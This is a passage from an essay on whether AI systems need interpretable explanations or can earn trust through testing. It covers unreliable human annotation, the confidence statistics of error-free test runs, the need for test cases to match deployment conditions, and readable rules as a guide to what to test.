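But human corrections are not always reliable either. People barely agreed with one another about texture, and agreed only modestly about edges and shapes. Here the predicate has a clear name, but it is unclear from the photograph whether it applies.

### Trust from testing

People rely on many things they cannot explain because those things have worked often enough. Marra and colleagues accept this for AI and regard explanations as optional where a system has earned enough trust. Lipton similarly pointed out that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, then trust in a sufficiently accurate model is justified even if the model is not interpretable.

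Testing can provide good evidence. If a system makes no mistakes on 3,000 cases drawn at random from those it will face, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. This is true for both neural networks and lists of rules, and it requires none of the first three premises.

Testing does depend on a version of the fourth, since the test cases have to resemble the cases in use. The hospital that repeats its allergy tests every year could run 3,000 trials without encountering an outdated result. Very rare failures also take many more trials to rule out. It would take about three million to show, with the same confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million cases. A proof can cover all of those cases at once, if its predicates are sound enough to justify the effort.

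Readable rules are most useful here as a guide to what to test. The data scientists who noticed the condition about the future tense could have collected present-tense sentences and counted the errors. A doctor who reads the penicillin rule can see that it has no condition on the test date, and can try the program on old results before the hospital relies on it.
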